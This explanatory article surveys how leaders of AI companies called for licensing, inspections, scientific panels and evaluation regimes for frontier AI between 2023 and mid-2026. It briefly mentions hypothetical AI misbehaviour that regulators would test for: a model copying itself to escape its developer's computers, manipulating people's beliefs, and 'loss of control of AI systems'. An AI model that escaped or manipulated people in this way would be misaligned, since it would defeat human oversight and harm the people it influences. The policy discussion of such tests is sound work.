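# AI company chief executives' calls for international controls on AI, from the 2023 open letter to the UN Security Council

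## What did AI company leaders sign in 2023?

On 30 May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence open letter on the risk of human extinction from AI. Since that year, leaders of the few companies that build the world's most capable AI systems have said publicly that the technology could endanger humanity. Several have also asked governments to control it through permits, international inspections or limits on how fast it advances.

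That letter contained no appeal to the United Nations and no request for controls of any kind. Company leaders requested controls in separate statements, some of them in the same month. Altman and Amodei appealed to the UN more than three years later, when they spoke before the Security Council on 23 September 2026, as Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*.

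### The companies and their terms

In late 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text on request. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text and can do many jobs without special training for each. Google hurried to catch up with a chatbot called Bard, and Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, built the technology into its search engine, Bing. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which could compose songs and summarise long documents. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that it passed a simulated bar exam in one of OpenAI's own tests.

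GPT-4 was a frontier model, meaning one of the most generally capable AI models of its time. A frontier model from 2023 is far behind the frontier models of 2026.

Few companies could build such a model, in large part because of the compute required, meaning the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training Google's PaLM took about a trillion trillion (10²⁴) of them, according to a June 2023 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco non-profit that organised the one-sentence letter. Up to then, models had tended to become more capable as developers made them larger and trained them on more specialised chips, which gave an advantage to companies that could afford the chips.

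According to TIME, OpenAI, Google's DeepMind and Anthropic (founded by former OpenAI researchers) were widely seen as the most advanced AI labs in the spring of 2023. Meta, the owner of Facebook, was close behind.

Two more terms come up often in these company leaders' requests. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in most fields. Nobody had built it in 2023, but much of the worry was about what would happen if somebody did. Licensing means developers need official permission before training or releasing certain models, roughly as drug makers need approval before selling a medicine.

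People cared what the heads of these firms thought partly because these executives knew their own systems better than outsiders could, and partly because they could slow down. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, called their position unusual because they were racing to build a technology while arguing that it posed grave risks and needed tighter regulation. Politicians were already listening to them. In May 2023 Altman and Amodei met President Biden and Vice President Harris to talk about AI regulation, and Altman then testified before a Senate subcommittee.

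### The pause letter

The earlier open letter that spring, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), came from outside the leading companies. It is dated 22 March, about a week after the release of GPT-4. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Its staff wrote the letter after consulting AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the other signatories had no part in the drafting. Elon Musk's foundation was one of the institute's main funders, according to an EU register cited in *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'* (Narayan, Hu and colleagues).

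The open letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and should include every key developer. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". Companies could keep selling and improving their existing models. They would use the pause to write shared safety rules with independent experts, and outsiders would audit the result.

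The institute also wanted lasting changes in government: regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of compute, watermarks to distinguish synthetic content from real, legal liability for harm from AI, and public money for safety research. It quoted a recent OpenAI statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast their compute grew. The institute agreed and said that point had come.

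Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out that the letter did not define what made a system "more powerful than GPT-4" or explain how anyone would verify a pause. A few days later, the Future of Life Institute partly answered this criticism in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023). It wrote that most researchers accept the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could cover every run above a set amount. An amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model is called a compute threshold. The institute did not propose a number for it.

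It also speculated that the labs would privately welcome a pause and kept going only because their competitors did. If so, each company would have found it easier to accept a pause that bound all of them than to stop alone. None of the leading labs agreed to pause.

Kahn counted more than 1,100 signatures on the open letter on 29 March. Two days later there were more than 1,800, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023), and the institute's page now shows 31,810.

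Musk was the most famous company head on the list. He had co-founded OpenAI in 2015, given it a great deal of money and left its board in 2018. In March 2023 he ran Tesla and SpaceX and had not yet announced an AI company to compete with OpenAI, but by July he had one, xAI, as Fortune (2023) noted. Emad Mostaque, head of Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, also signed, but said on Twitter that a six-month pause was probably not the best idea, according to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*. Connor Leahy, head of Conjecture, a smaller AI firm, signed too.

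Most of the people who would have had to stop a training run did not sign the letter. Some DeepMind and Microsoft employees signed, but Vice found no signatories from OpenAI, and TIME later noted that the most powerful AI company leaders were missing. Anthropic's spokesperson told Kahn it was helpful that people were debating different approaches to safety, without committing the company to anything. At an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April, Altman said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause".

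Altman's and Bill Gates's names appeared near the top of an early version of the list, but both entries were fake, as the institute's Anthony Aguirre confirmed to Gorrell in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*. Vice reported that impersonators had also added China's president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. The institute said that somebody had shared the letter on social media before it was ready to publish, and that it had since improved its checks.

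### The Statement on AI Risk

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety took a very different approach with its *Statement on AI Risk*. The entire text that people signed is one 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The organisation now hosts it under the title *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*.

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the day of release, Roose reported. This time they included the leaders of the three most advanced labs, along with Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, and senior executives at Microsoft and Google. Among the scientists were OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and two winners of the Turing Award, one of the highest honours in computing. They were Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely about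 the dangers of AI. Professors from Chinese universities also signed. So did Gates, and this time his signature was real. The organisers confirmed names by email or through personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), and so avoided a repeat of the fake signatures in March.

The table shows where six company heads stood on the two letters.

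| Company head | Company in spring 2023 | Pause letter | Statement on AI Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | No (forged entry) | Yes |
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | No | Yes |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | No | Yes |
| Emad Mostaque | Stability AI | Yes | Yes |
| Connor Leahy | Conjecture | Yes | Yes |
| Elon Musk | Tesla, SpaceX | Yes | No |

The organisers pointed out in their press release that "leaders from Meta have not signed", though a later copy of the list includes one research scientist from Meta's AI division. Mobile World Live observed that the company had recently been suggesting that fears about AI were overblown, and LeCun had dismissed the idea that AI threatened human existence. LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on neural networks, the technology underneath modern AI, so the small group of people who had done most to invent the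 field disagreed about its dangers.

LeCun did not sign the Statement on AI Risk, as The Decoder's *Existential risk* reported at the time. His name did appear on the pause letter that spring, but an impersonator had added it.

### Why the Statement was one sentence long

David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, suggested a single-sentence statement to draw broader agreement. Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, told Roose that the organisers had not wanted to push a menu of thirty possible interventions, because a long list "dilutes the message". *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) quotes Hendrycks as saying that with a longer text, "people might object to small details". The pause letter had just drawn objections even from a signatory, Mostaque, who disagreed with its main request.

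Because the Statement was so short, people could sign it for quite different reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone unless people make a desperate effort to prevent it, had wanted the pause letter to go much further. He still signed the Statement, which he described to Fast Company as "a tent large enough to include me". He said it sounds true both to people who think the problem is more or less under control and to people who expect the worst.

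The organisers also had a social aim. They wrote in a short preamble that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to make it common knowledge how many experts shared that concern. Hendrycks called the letter a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had worried only in private. The letter served that aim well. The heads of the three leading labs had now said in writing that they took extinction seriously, so after 30 May 2023 critics could no longer attribute the concern to only a few eccentrics on the edge of the field.

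The sentence is almost no help, though, in working out what those leaders wanted done. It mentions no institution or rule and is addressed to no one in particular. "Global priority" leaves open whose priority it should be and what they should give up for it. The sentence includes no estimate of how likely extinction is or when it might happen, and no explanation of how AI would cause it. A person could sign it and then oppose licensing, inspections and a pause without contradicting it. Meyer suspected that this was a large part of the appeal for people like Altman, since the sentence didn't limit what the companies could do later. That may be too cynical about anyone's motives, but it is a fair description of the text. Some critics of both letters also complained that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing.

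Hendrycks went further in the press release, saying that reducing the risk would "require global action" and comparing the effort needed to the one countries had made against nuclear war. Hendrycks was speaking for the organisers, and the signatories had agreed only to the sentence. Hendrycks also expressed hope that the letter would inspire more thought about which policies could reduce the risks.

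On the day of the letter, Roose reported that Altman supported government licences for makers of the largest AI models. He also reported that, in a blog post the week before, Altman and two OpenAI colleagues had proposed an international safety organisation similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Neither idea appears in the Statement on AI Risk, so Hassabis and Amodei did not endorse either one by signing it.

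## What controls did company leaders propose in 2023?

Altman made his most ambitious request of the year in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short post published on the company's website on 22 May, eight days before the Statement on AI Risk. He wrote it with fellow OpenAI founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman. They called it conceivable that within ten years AI would outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They also thought it might threaten humanity's survival, so reacting only after something went wrong would not be enough.

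### OpenAI's requests

They first proposed that the leading projects coordinate, so that developers could keep superintelligence safe and society could adjust to it. Major governments could set up a single project that many existing ones would join. Alternatively, everyone could agree to limit how much the capability of frontier models grows each year, with the agreement backed by a new organisation.

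A joint project would require competing companies to hand over at least some of their work, while a yearly limit on growth in AI capability would let them stay separate and keep competing, but only up to a certain speed. OpenAI didn't choose between the two. It also didn't suggest how large the yearly increase should be or how to measure it. Measuring it would be hard, because a model whose test score rises from 80% to 90% may have improved a little or a lot. Still, the yearly limit is the most radical idea in OpenAI's post, because a company could pass every safety test and still have to wait.

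OpenAI made the best-known request, for "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material into weapons. OpenAI wanted a comparable authority over any AI project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers were meeting safety standards, restrict how widely they deployed a system, and set security requirements.

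To find the projects, the authority would need to know who was training very large models. OpenAI thought that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way" toward this, and that it gave some hope that the idea was practical. Large quantities of chips and electricity are easier to notice than software.

OpenAI did not expect this authority to appear at once, but said the world would "likely" need it "eventually". In the meantime, companies could voluntarily start doing some of what it might one day require, and individual countries could then put the same rules into effect. OpenAI also wanted the authority to focus on existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to each country. That would probably make an agreement easier to reach, since governments that disagree about free speech might still agree on preventing human extinction.

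The third item on OpenAI's list was the technical ability to make a superintelligence safe, which the company called an open research question. The inspectorate depends on this ability, which is not itself a control. Inspectors can check whether a company has followed a safety standard, but nobody will know what the standard should require until someone works out how to make a superintelligence safe.

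OpenAI also asked for strong public oversight. It wrote that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits and default behaviour of AI systems, and that individual users should have a lot of freedom within those limits. It said it did not know how to design a process for these decisions but would experiment.

### What the plan exempted and what it left open

OpenAI wanted companies and open-source projects (which publish their models for anyone to use and change) to be able to develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. It thought the systems already on the market posed risks similar to those of other internet technologies. GPT-4 would therefore have been exempt, along with everything OpenAI's competitors were selling. OpenAI argued that applying the same standards to much weaker systems would draw attention away from the dangerous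 ones. That is a decent argument, since inspectors who have to check every chatbot have less time for the projects that might go badly wrong. But OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the exemption, because it sold a chatbot.

OpenAI gave two reasons for building superintelligence rather than stopping. It expected the technology to lead to a much better world, with gains in education, creative work and economic growth. It also thought that stopping would be risky and difficult, because the benefits are enormous, the cost of building a superintelligence falls each year, and more and more groups are trying. It said that preventing all of them would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail.

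The second reason is weaker than it looks, because most of it also applies to OpenAI's own plan. A ban and an inspectorate both need somebody to find out who is training a very powerful model, and both have the same problem if falling costs let more groups do it in secret. A better argument for inspection over a ban, which the post doesn't include, is that a developer who can get permission has less reason to hide than one who can't.

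OpenAI also left out most of the details needed to turn the idea into an institution. It gave no figure for the threshold and no list of countries that would have to join. It did not discuss what would happen if a government refused to admit inspectors, or if a company failed a test and released its model anyway. Nor did it mention the United Nations. These omissions are forgivable in a blog post offering "initial thinking", but they leave open who would create the inspectorate OpenAI asked for.

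### Altman's plan for the US Senate

Six days before that post, Altman had described a national version to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, includes an exchange in which Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms, in plain English, that they would make as "queen or king for a day". Altman replied with three:

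1. A new agency would license any project "above a certain scale of capabilities". It could take the licence away again and would make sure that developers met safety standards.
2. Those standards would include tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model would have to pass before release. One of Altman's examples was whether a model could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers.
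3. Independent experts, from outside both the company and the agency, would audit whether the model met the standards.

Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run such a system. "I love my current job," Altman said.

Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models the law would cover. Altman said the easiest answer was a compute threshold, which the government would have to adjust, for example by lowering it as developers found more efficient ways to train models. He preferred a threshold based on what a model could do, which he said would be harder to write but more accurate. When Ossoff asked for examples, Altman suggested the ability to manipulate a person's behaviour or beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents.

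The first of these examples, influencing a person's beliefs, is hard to reconcile with the rest of the plan. Altman told another senator, Mazie Hirono, that licensing was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most things a person can, rather than for what models could do at the time. But a chatbot from 2023 could already influence somebody's beliefs at least slightly, so a law with that wording might have covered GPT-4. Altman had also said yes when Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether "these tools you're creating" should need a licence, so a senator could easily have concluded that he wanted one for ChatGPT.

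It is also unclear when a developer would need permission. Altman told Kennedy about tests before a model's release, but told Senator Josh Hawley that the important standards were those a model must pass "before training". The difference matters if people fear that a model might escape during development. Altman's written statement for the same hearing, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), covered both stages. In it, he also asked for something less strict, "a combination of licensing or registration requirements". A developer who only has to register must tell the government about a model but can proceed without approval.

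Hawley had been asking about the pause letter when Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. The company would apparently have met the letter's main demand for a while without agreeing to it. But Altman rejected a "calendar-clock pause", as the U.S. Senate record words it, because nobody had said what would happen after the six months. He did expect that developers would someday find something they didn't understand and need to stop.

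Altman was more tentative about international controls than OpenAI would be in its later post. He told Senator Dick Durbin that the United States should act first but that "we do need something global", and cited the IAEA as a precedent. He conceded that this sounded naive but argued that it could work because few companies made competitive chips and the United States had power over them, so it could set standards that other countries would need to follow. When Graham objected that no world organisation would work without China, Altman said it didn't necessarily have to be a world organisation, as long as the controls had global effect. In his written statement, he asked policymakers only to examine "potential intergovernmental oversight mechanisms".

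Not everyone at the hearing wanted a new agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM argued that regulators should focus on how people use AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, and that existing agencies could handle much of the regulation. When Graham asked about an agency for the technology itself, she answered "I don't think so", but she later told Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine the need for a specialised one. Hawley thought agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and preferred to let people sue AI companies.

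The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, liked the idea of licensing but worried about who would carry it out. He told the witnesses that if an agency lacked money and scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around them". This seems the most practical objection of the day, because all three parts of Altman's plan needed people who understood frontier models as well as the companies did, and in 2023 most of those people worked for the companies.

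### Microsoft's licences and Google's regulators

Nine days after the hearing, Microsoft published a much more detailed plan, *Governing AI*. In it, Smith (2023) endorsed Altman's call for licensing and a new regulator to run it. Brad Smith was Microsoft's president and vice chair, not its chief executive.

Smith divided the technology into layers and proposed different rules for each. Applications, the programs people use, would mostly come under existing law. For example, a bank that may not discriminate in mortgage decisions may not use AI to do so. The most capable models and the datacentres that ran them would need licences.

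A developer applying for a model licence would have to notify the regulator before a large training run, look for dangerous or unexpected capabilities, and have its own staff and outside experts test the model before release. The developer would keep monitoring the model afterwards. Altman's testimony did not specify when the regulator would be involved, but under this proposal it would be involved from before training until after release.

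Smith agreed with Altman that compute was an imperfect way to decide which models to cover, and expected it to get worse as developers learned to do more with less compute. Smith still proposed starting with a compute threshold and replacing it with one based on capabilities "in short order". That change might not be easy, because a regulator can ask how much compute a developer plans to use, but neither of them can be sure beforehand what the model will be able to do. According to the same document, some capabilities of large models had surprised their developers, who could not see them in smaller versions and sometimes discovered them only after a limited release.

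The licences for datacentres were Microsoft's own addition. OpenAI had developed GPT-4 on a supercomputer with more than 10,000 advanced chips, which Microsoft built for it in Iowa. Few datacentres could do such work, so Smith saw them as a good place to enforce the rules. An operator would need to meet cybersecurity and physical security standards. For sensitive uses, it might also have to check who its customers were, as banks do to prevent money laundering, and it might report any use of compute that looked like a large training run. Developers could choose among licensed datacentres or build their own to the same standards.

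That makes the plan easier to enforce than Altman's. But Microsoft was already in the business it was asking the government to license, and newcomers would need the same licence.

Smith wanted national licensing, not a world inspectorate, to provide "a footing for international cooperation" among countries with shared safety and security goals. The document explains that national rules would not be enough because anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers it has learned in training, can easily move them to another country. By September, Hawley had evidently accepted the idea of a regulator, and Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) was backing his and Blumenthal's specific plan for licensing under an independent oversight body.

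Google took a different approach. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called for international cooperation, which is compatible with almost any of these plans. For domestic regulation, a Google policy paper that Smith quotes recommended that governments "direct sectoral regulators to update existing oversight and enforcement regimes" to cover AI. A sectoral regulator oversees one field, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. Smith agreed, but only for applications of AI. Existing regulators know a lot about drugs or aircraft, but it isn't obvious which of them would be responsible for a general-purpose model that might escape from its developer before anyone had used it.

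### Hassabis, Suleyman and a panel of scientists

The autumn proposals were more modest at first. In October, just before a British government summit on AI safety, Hassabis compared AI to climate change in an interview with the Guardian. He argued that the world had taken too long to coordinate its response to climate change and must not delay similarly with AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*.

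Hassabis wanted to build international institutions in stages, DailyAI reported in *DeepMind's CEO draws comparison between AI risks and the climate crisis*. The first would resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body that assesses climate research for governments. The second would be an equivalent of CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund, and would research AI safety. Finally, there might be "some kind of equivalent one day of the IAEA, which actually audits these things".

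Hassabis's sequence makes good sense because auditors need to know what to test for, and the first two bodies could help them find out. But he wanted to avoid repeating the slow response to climate change, and the first body he proposed was modelled on the IPCC, which was part of that response. The IPCC tells governments what scientists know about the climate but cannot make them act on it. The only proposed body that would check on companies came last, and Hassabis qualified it with "maybe". Reaching that stage would also depend on governments, and in February 2025 he told Axios that agreement among most nations was only getting harder (*Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, 2025).

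Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection AI and Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, also modelled their proposal on the IPCC, but wanted a body that would stay out of regulation. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023), published in the Financial Times, they argued that politicians did not yet understand what they would be regulating, and warned against charging "head first into over-regulating" before that changed. They proposed an International Panel on AI Safety, led by computer scientists instead of diplomats, that would report regularly on which models existed, what they could do and where they might be in three years.

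Like the IPCC, the panel would do no original research and propose no policies, which Suleyman and Schmidt thought would keep it free of conflicts of interest. They also recognised that companies do much of the leading work in AI and don't have to publish it, a problem the IPCC does not have to the same degree. They argued that a trusted panel would create an expectation that companies share information, even before any law required it. If companies refused, the panel would have to rely on public information. It might then know least about the newest and most powerful models, the ones governments would most want to hear about.

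A fuller version with seven authors followed on 27 October. Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* that the panel should have steady funding, members from around the world and independence from commercial bias. It should protect companies' intellectual property so that they would feel comfortable sharing details, and it should "avoid acquiring regulatory or policymaking authority". Suleyman and his colleagues hoped a successful panel might lead to further cooperation.

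Dario Amodei was one of the seven. Anthropic had already spoken at the UN Security Council in July, and Amodei would speak there in person three years later. But the international body he endorsed in October 2023 would have had no power to inspect datacentres or delay models.

### Where the proposals conflict

Some of these plans could run at the same time. A scientific panel could tell an American licensing agency what to look for, and Smith would have let existing regulators handle applications while a new one handled the largest models. The leaders disagreed mainly about what governments should do first. Altman and Smith wanted them to start building a licensing system. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted them to learn more before regulating much, and Hassabis wanted to begin with scientific reports. Governments might have had time for Hassabis's whole sequence if dangerous systems were ten years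 away, but with only three years, a panel might have produced just a few good reports.

The companies also disagreed about whether any existing model needed new controls. OpenAI's international plan excluded all existing models, including GPT-4. Smith used GPT-4 as an example of the "highly capable" models covered by the licensing section, but also wrote that the aim was not to regulate the wide range of models already in use.

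Altman's positions on the speed of AI development are hard to reconcile. When Senator Peter Welch asked him about the dangers of a new agency, Altman first said that it could slow American companies down and let China or somebody else get ahead. Six days later, in a post with two colleagues, he suggested limiting how fast frontier AI could advance each year. An American agency could not impose that limit on Chinese developers, so the two positions are compatible only if China accepts the same limit. The post contains no plan for persuading China to do so.

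The table compares the proposals as they stood in 2023.

| Proposer | Body | Powers | Trigger | Binding or voluntary | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on pace | Joint government project, or an agreement with a new organisation behind it | Under the agreement, limit yearly growth in capability | Work at the frontier | Not settled | International |
| OpenAI, on inspection | IAEA-style authority | Inspect, audit, test, restrict deployment, set security requirements | Capability or compute threshold | Voluntary at first, binding later | National steps, then international |
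| Altman, to the Senate | New US agency, plus independent auditors | Grant and withdraw licences, enforce safety standards | Capability threshold preferred, compute threshold easier | Binding | National first, with global standards to follow |
| Microsoft | New regulator | License top models and their datacentres, require testing and monitoring | Compute threshold, later capability | Binding | National, with cooperation between countries |
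| Google | Existing sectoral regulators | Update current rules and enforce them | Use of AI in a regulated field | Binding | National; Pichai also called for international cooperation |
| Hassabis | Bodies like the IPCC, then CERN, then perhaps the IAEA | Report, then research, then audit | Not specified | Reports without binding force; audits not settled | International |
| Suleyman, Schmidt, Amodei and others | International Panel on AI Safety | Assess evidence and publish findings | None | Voluntary | International |

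## How did the proposals change between 2024 and July 2026?

In a Washington Post article in July 2024, Altman described AI as a race between democratic and authoritarian versions of the technology, with the United States on one side and China and Russia on the other. According to GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, he asked for better cybersecurity, investment in infrastructure and new models for governing AI globally. He still wanted international governance, but it was now one request among several, and he cared most about keeping the United States ahead.

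### Altman's return to the Senate

On 8 May 2025, Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee, two years after proposing a licensing agency to a Judiciary subcommittee. The chair, Ted Cruz, wanted rules as light as those for the early internet. He asked how harmful it would be to follow the European Union and create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025).

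The question was loaded, and Altman didn't distinguish between supporting licensing and supporting a heavy-handed version of it. He argued that American influence depends on making the products people most want, and that if rules held US companies back, people would use somebody else's. He later told Senator Eric Schmitt that OpenAI staff had a running joke about announcing a great new feature "not available in the EU" because of the long process there before a release.

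Altman still wanted some regulation. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, he said no, but added that he was now "more afraid" that regulation "could go too far". Senator Maria Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, needed to set standards for AI. The other three said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He preferred that the industry work out the standards and a government body then adopt them. In 2023 he had wanted an agency that could take away a developer's licence for breaking standards.

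Altman's opposition to prior approval in 2025 is hard to reconcile with his position in 2023, when he said that licensing was for the approach to AGI and not for the models of the day. Altman (2025) wrote in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, his prepared statement for the hearing, that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's time in office. By that forecast, the licensing system he had once wanted needed to be ready in less than four years, but he didn't ask for one in the statement, or for an international body.

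Brad Smith of Microsoft, who sat on the same panel, had proposed licences for both models and datacentres in 2023. He now told senators to be "very careful not to have these pre-approval requirements".

Neither man pointed to evidence that the models had become safer, but the politics had changed. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) connected the new tone to an administration that disliked regulation and to the rise of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The blogger thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. Altman explained the change by saying he had "learned more about how the world works", which is compatible with that guess.

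### New Delhi and the return of the IAEA

Nine months later, at a summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, Altman again asked for an international authority. He said that early versions of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away and that the world urgently needed safeguards. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), he expected that the world "may need something like the IAEA" to coordinate AI internationally, and especially to respond rapidly when circumstances changed.

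In New Delhi, Altman made the same comparison as in 2023 but described a different role for the authority. He mentioned only coordination and speed, and left out the inspections and audits in OpenAI's earlier post. Speed is a sensible goal, since governments can take years to negotiate a treaty and companies release new models every few months. But an authority can act quickly only if governments have agreed beforehand on what it may do, and Altman didn't say what that should be.

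He also warned that centralising AI "in one company or country could lead to ruin", but by the summer he was asking for one country to lead the body that would set the rules.

### OpenAI's compulsory test

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, asked Congress to require a government evaluation of the most capable models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, would do the testing once it had enough staff and expertise. Thirteen months earlier, Altman had not thought the government needed to set standards.

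However, OpenAI did not want CAISI to have a veto. CAISI's role would be to test models and recommend precautions, "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response, but could then release the model. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, the developer could release the model without waiting for the findings.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviewed the plan line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, and concluded that "mandatory" had become something closer to "advisory". She saw an advantage in preventing any single official from censoring a company's product, and noted that developers would remain liable for severe harms. But liability only helps after the harm has happened, and the plan is supposed to deal with catastrophes. Khan's objection to the deadline is even harder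 to answer, because CAISI would be most likely to miss it when several companies were releasing powerful models at once. The rule would therefore be weakest when the government had the most to check.

### Amodei's case for binding rules

Amodei had been asking for much less than a licence. In 2023 he endorsed a scientific panel with no regulatory authority. In 2024 he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks. In 2025 Anthropic supported state laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents but did not allow the government to stop a release.

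Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of 10 June 2026, that he had waited to call for detailed rules because lawmakers writing them in 2023 or 2024 would probably have aimed at the wrong risks. Under Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy, requirements that turned out to matter little could take up nearly all the compliance work. By 2026 he considered the dangers clear enough to write rules for. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and he expected biological risks to follow soon.

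Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wanted an AI regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Outside experts would have to test frontier models, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. President Trump had just signed an order that gave the government only voluntary access to new models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

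Anthropic (2026) published the details alongside the essay in its Advanced AI Framework. The rules would apply to a developer that trained models using more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The financial test would exempt a university that trained one large model, but also a small company that had found a cheap way to build a dangerous one. Like Smith in 2023, Anthropic thought a threshold based on capabilities might eventually make more sense.

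Developers would have to test for four kinds of risk:

- help with making biological weapons
- offensive cyber operations
- loss of control of AI systems
- automated research and development that could speed up or worsen the other three.

The developer would test its own models and publish a summary. Within six months of the law's passing, it would also have to start regularly hiring at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would read the company's unredacted risk report, get access to its most capable models, ask questions, and publish a review that said where it disagreed. Anthropic recognised that companies would be tempted to hire the least demanding evaluator, so it suggested that the government rate evaluators and, in important cases, assign the good ones at random. It also admitted that the evaluation profession was not yet mature, and thought a government agency might one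 day do the work instead.

### How the government could block a model

Amodei's essay supports blocking dangerous models more firmly than Anthropic's framework does. He wrote that the government should have the power to "block or deter" the deployment of a dangerous model. In its framework, Anthropic presented this power as a range of options and said lawmakers could start with something lighter.

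In the version it describes, an agency could act on any of four grounds:

1. The developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly.
4. The developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in use.

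The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from deploying more covered models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, make it restrict a model already in use.

Anthropic also suggested ways to keep the agency from abusing its power. The agency might have to sue the developer and let a court decide, with a faster process for imminent dangers. It might also have to act only on the four grounds, not on its own assessment of risk. This second limit would protect a company from a hostile official, but it would make the agency depend heavily on the evaluator's judgement. If a thorough evaluation missed a danger, the agency could not act, even if it had worrying evidence of its own.

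The comparison with aviation is also loose. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of airliner until the FAA has certified the design, but Anthropic's framework does not clearly require a developer to get approval before each release. It requires regular evaluation, and the fourth ground applies to models "as deployed", so the agency might often be dealing with a model already on sale. Amodei wrote that AI might soon look less like an aeroplane and more like nuclear material, and that governments might then need tougher measures, but he thought it was too early to design them.

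### Altman's international forum

A week after Amodei's essay, the heads of all three leading labs had lunch with G7 leaders in Évian, France. Altman told them, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). Capacity quoted his request for "an international forum for discussion" that would set globally accepted testing standards, provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and serve as "a venue for cooperation among nations".

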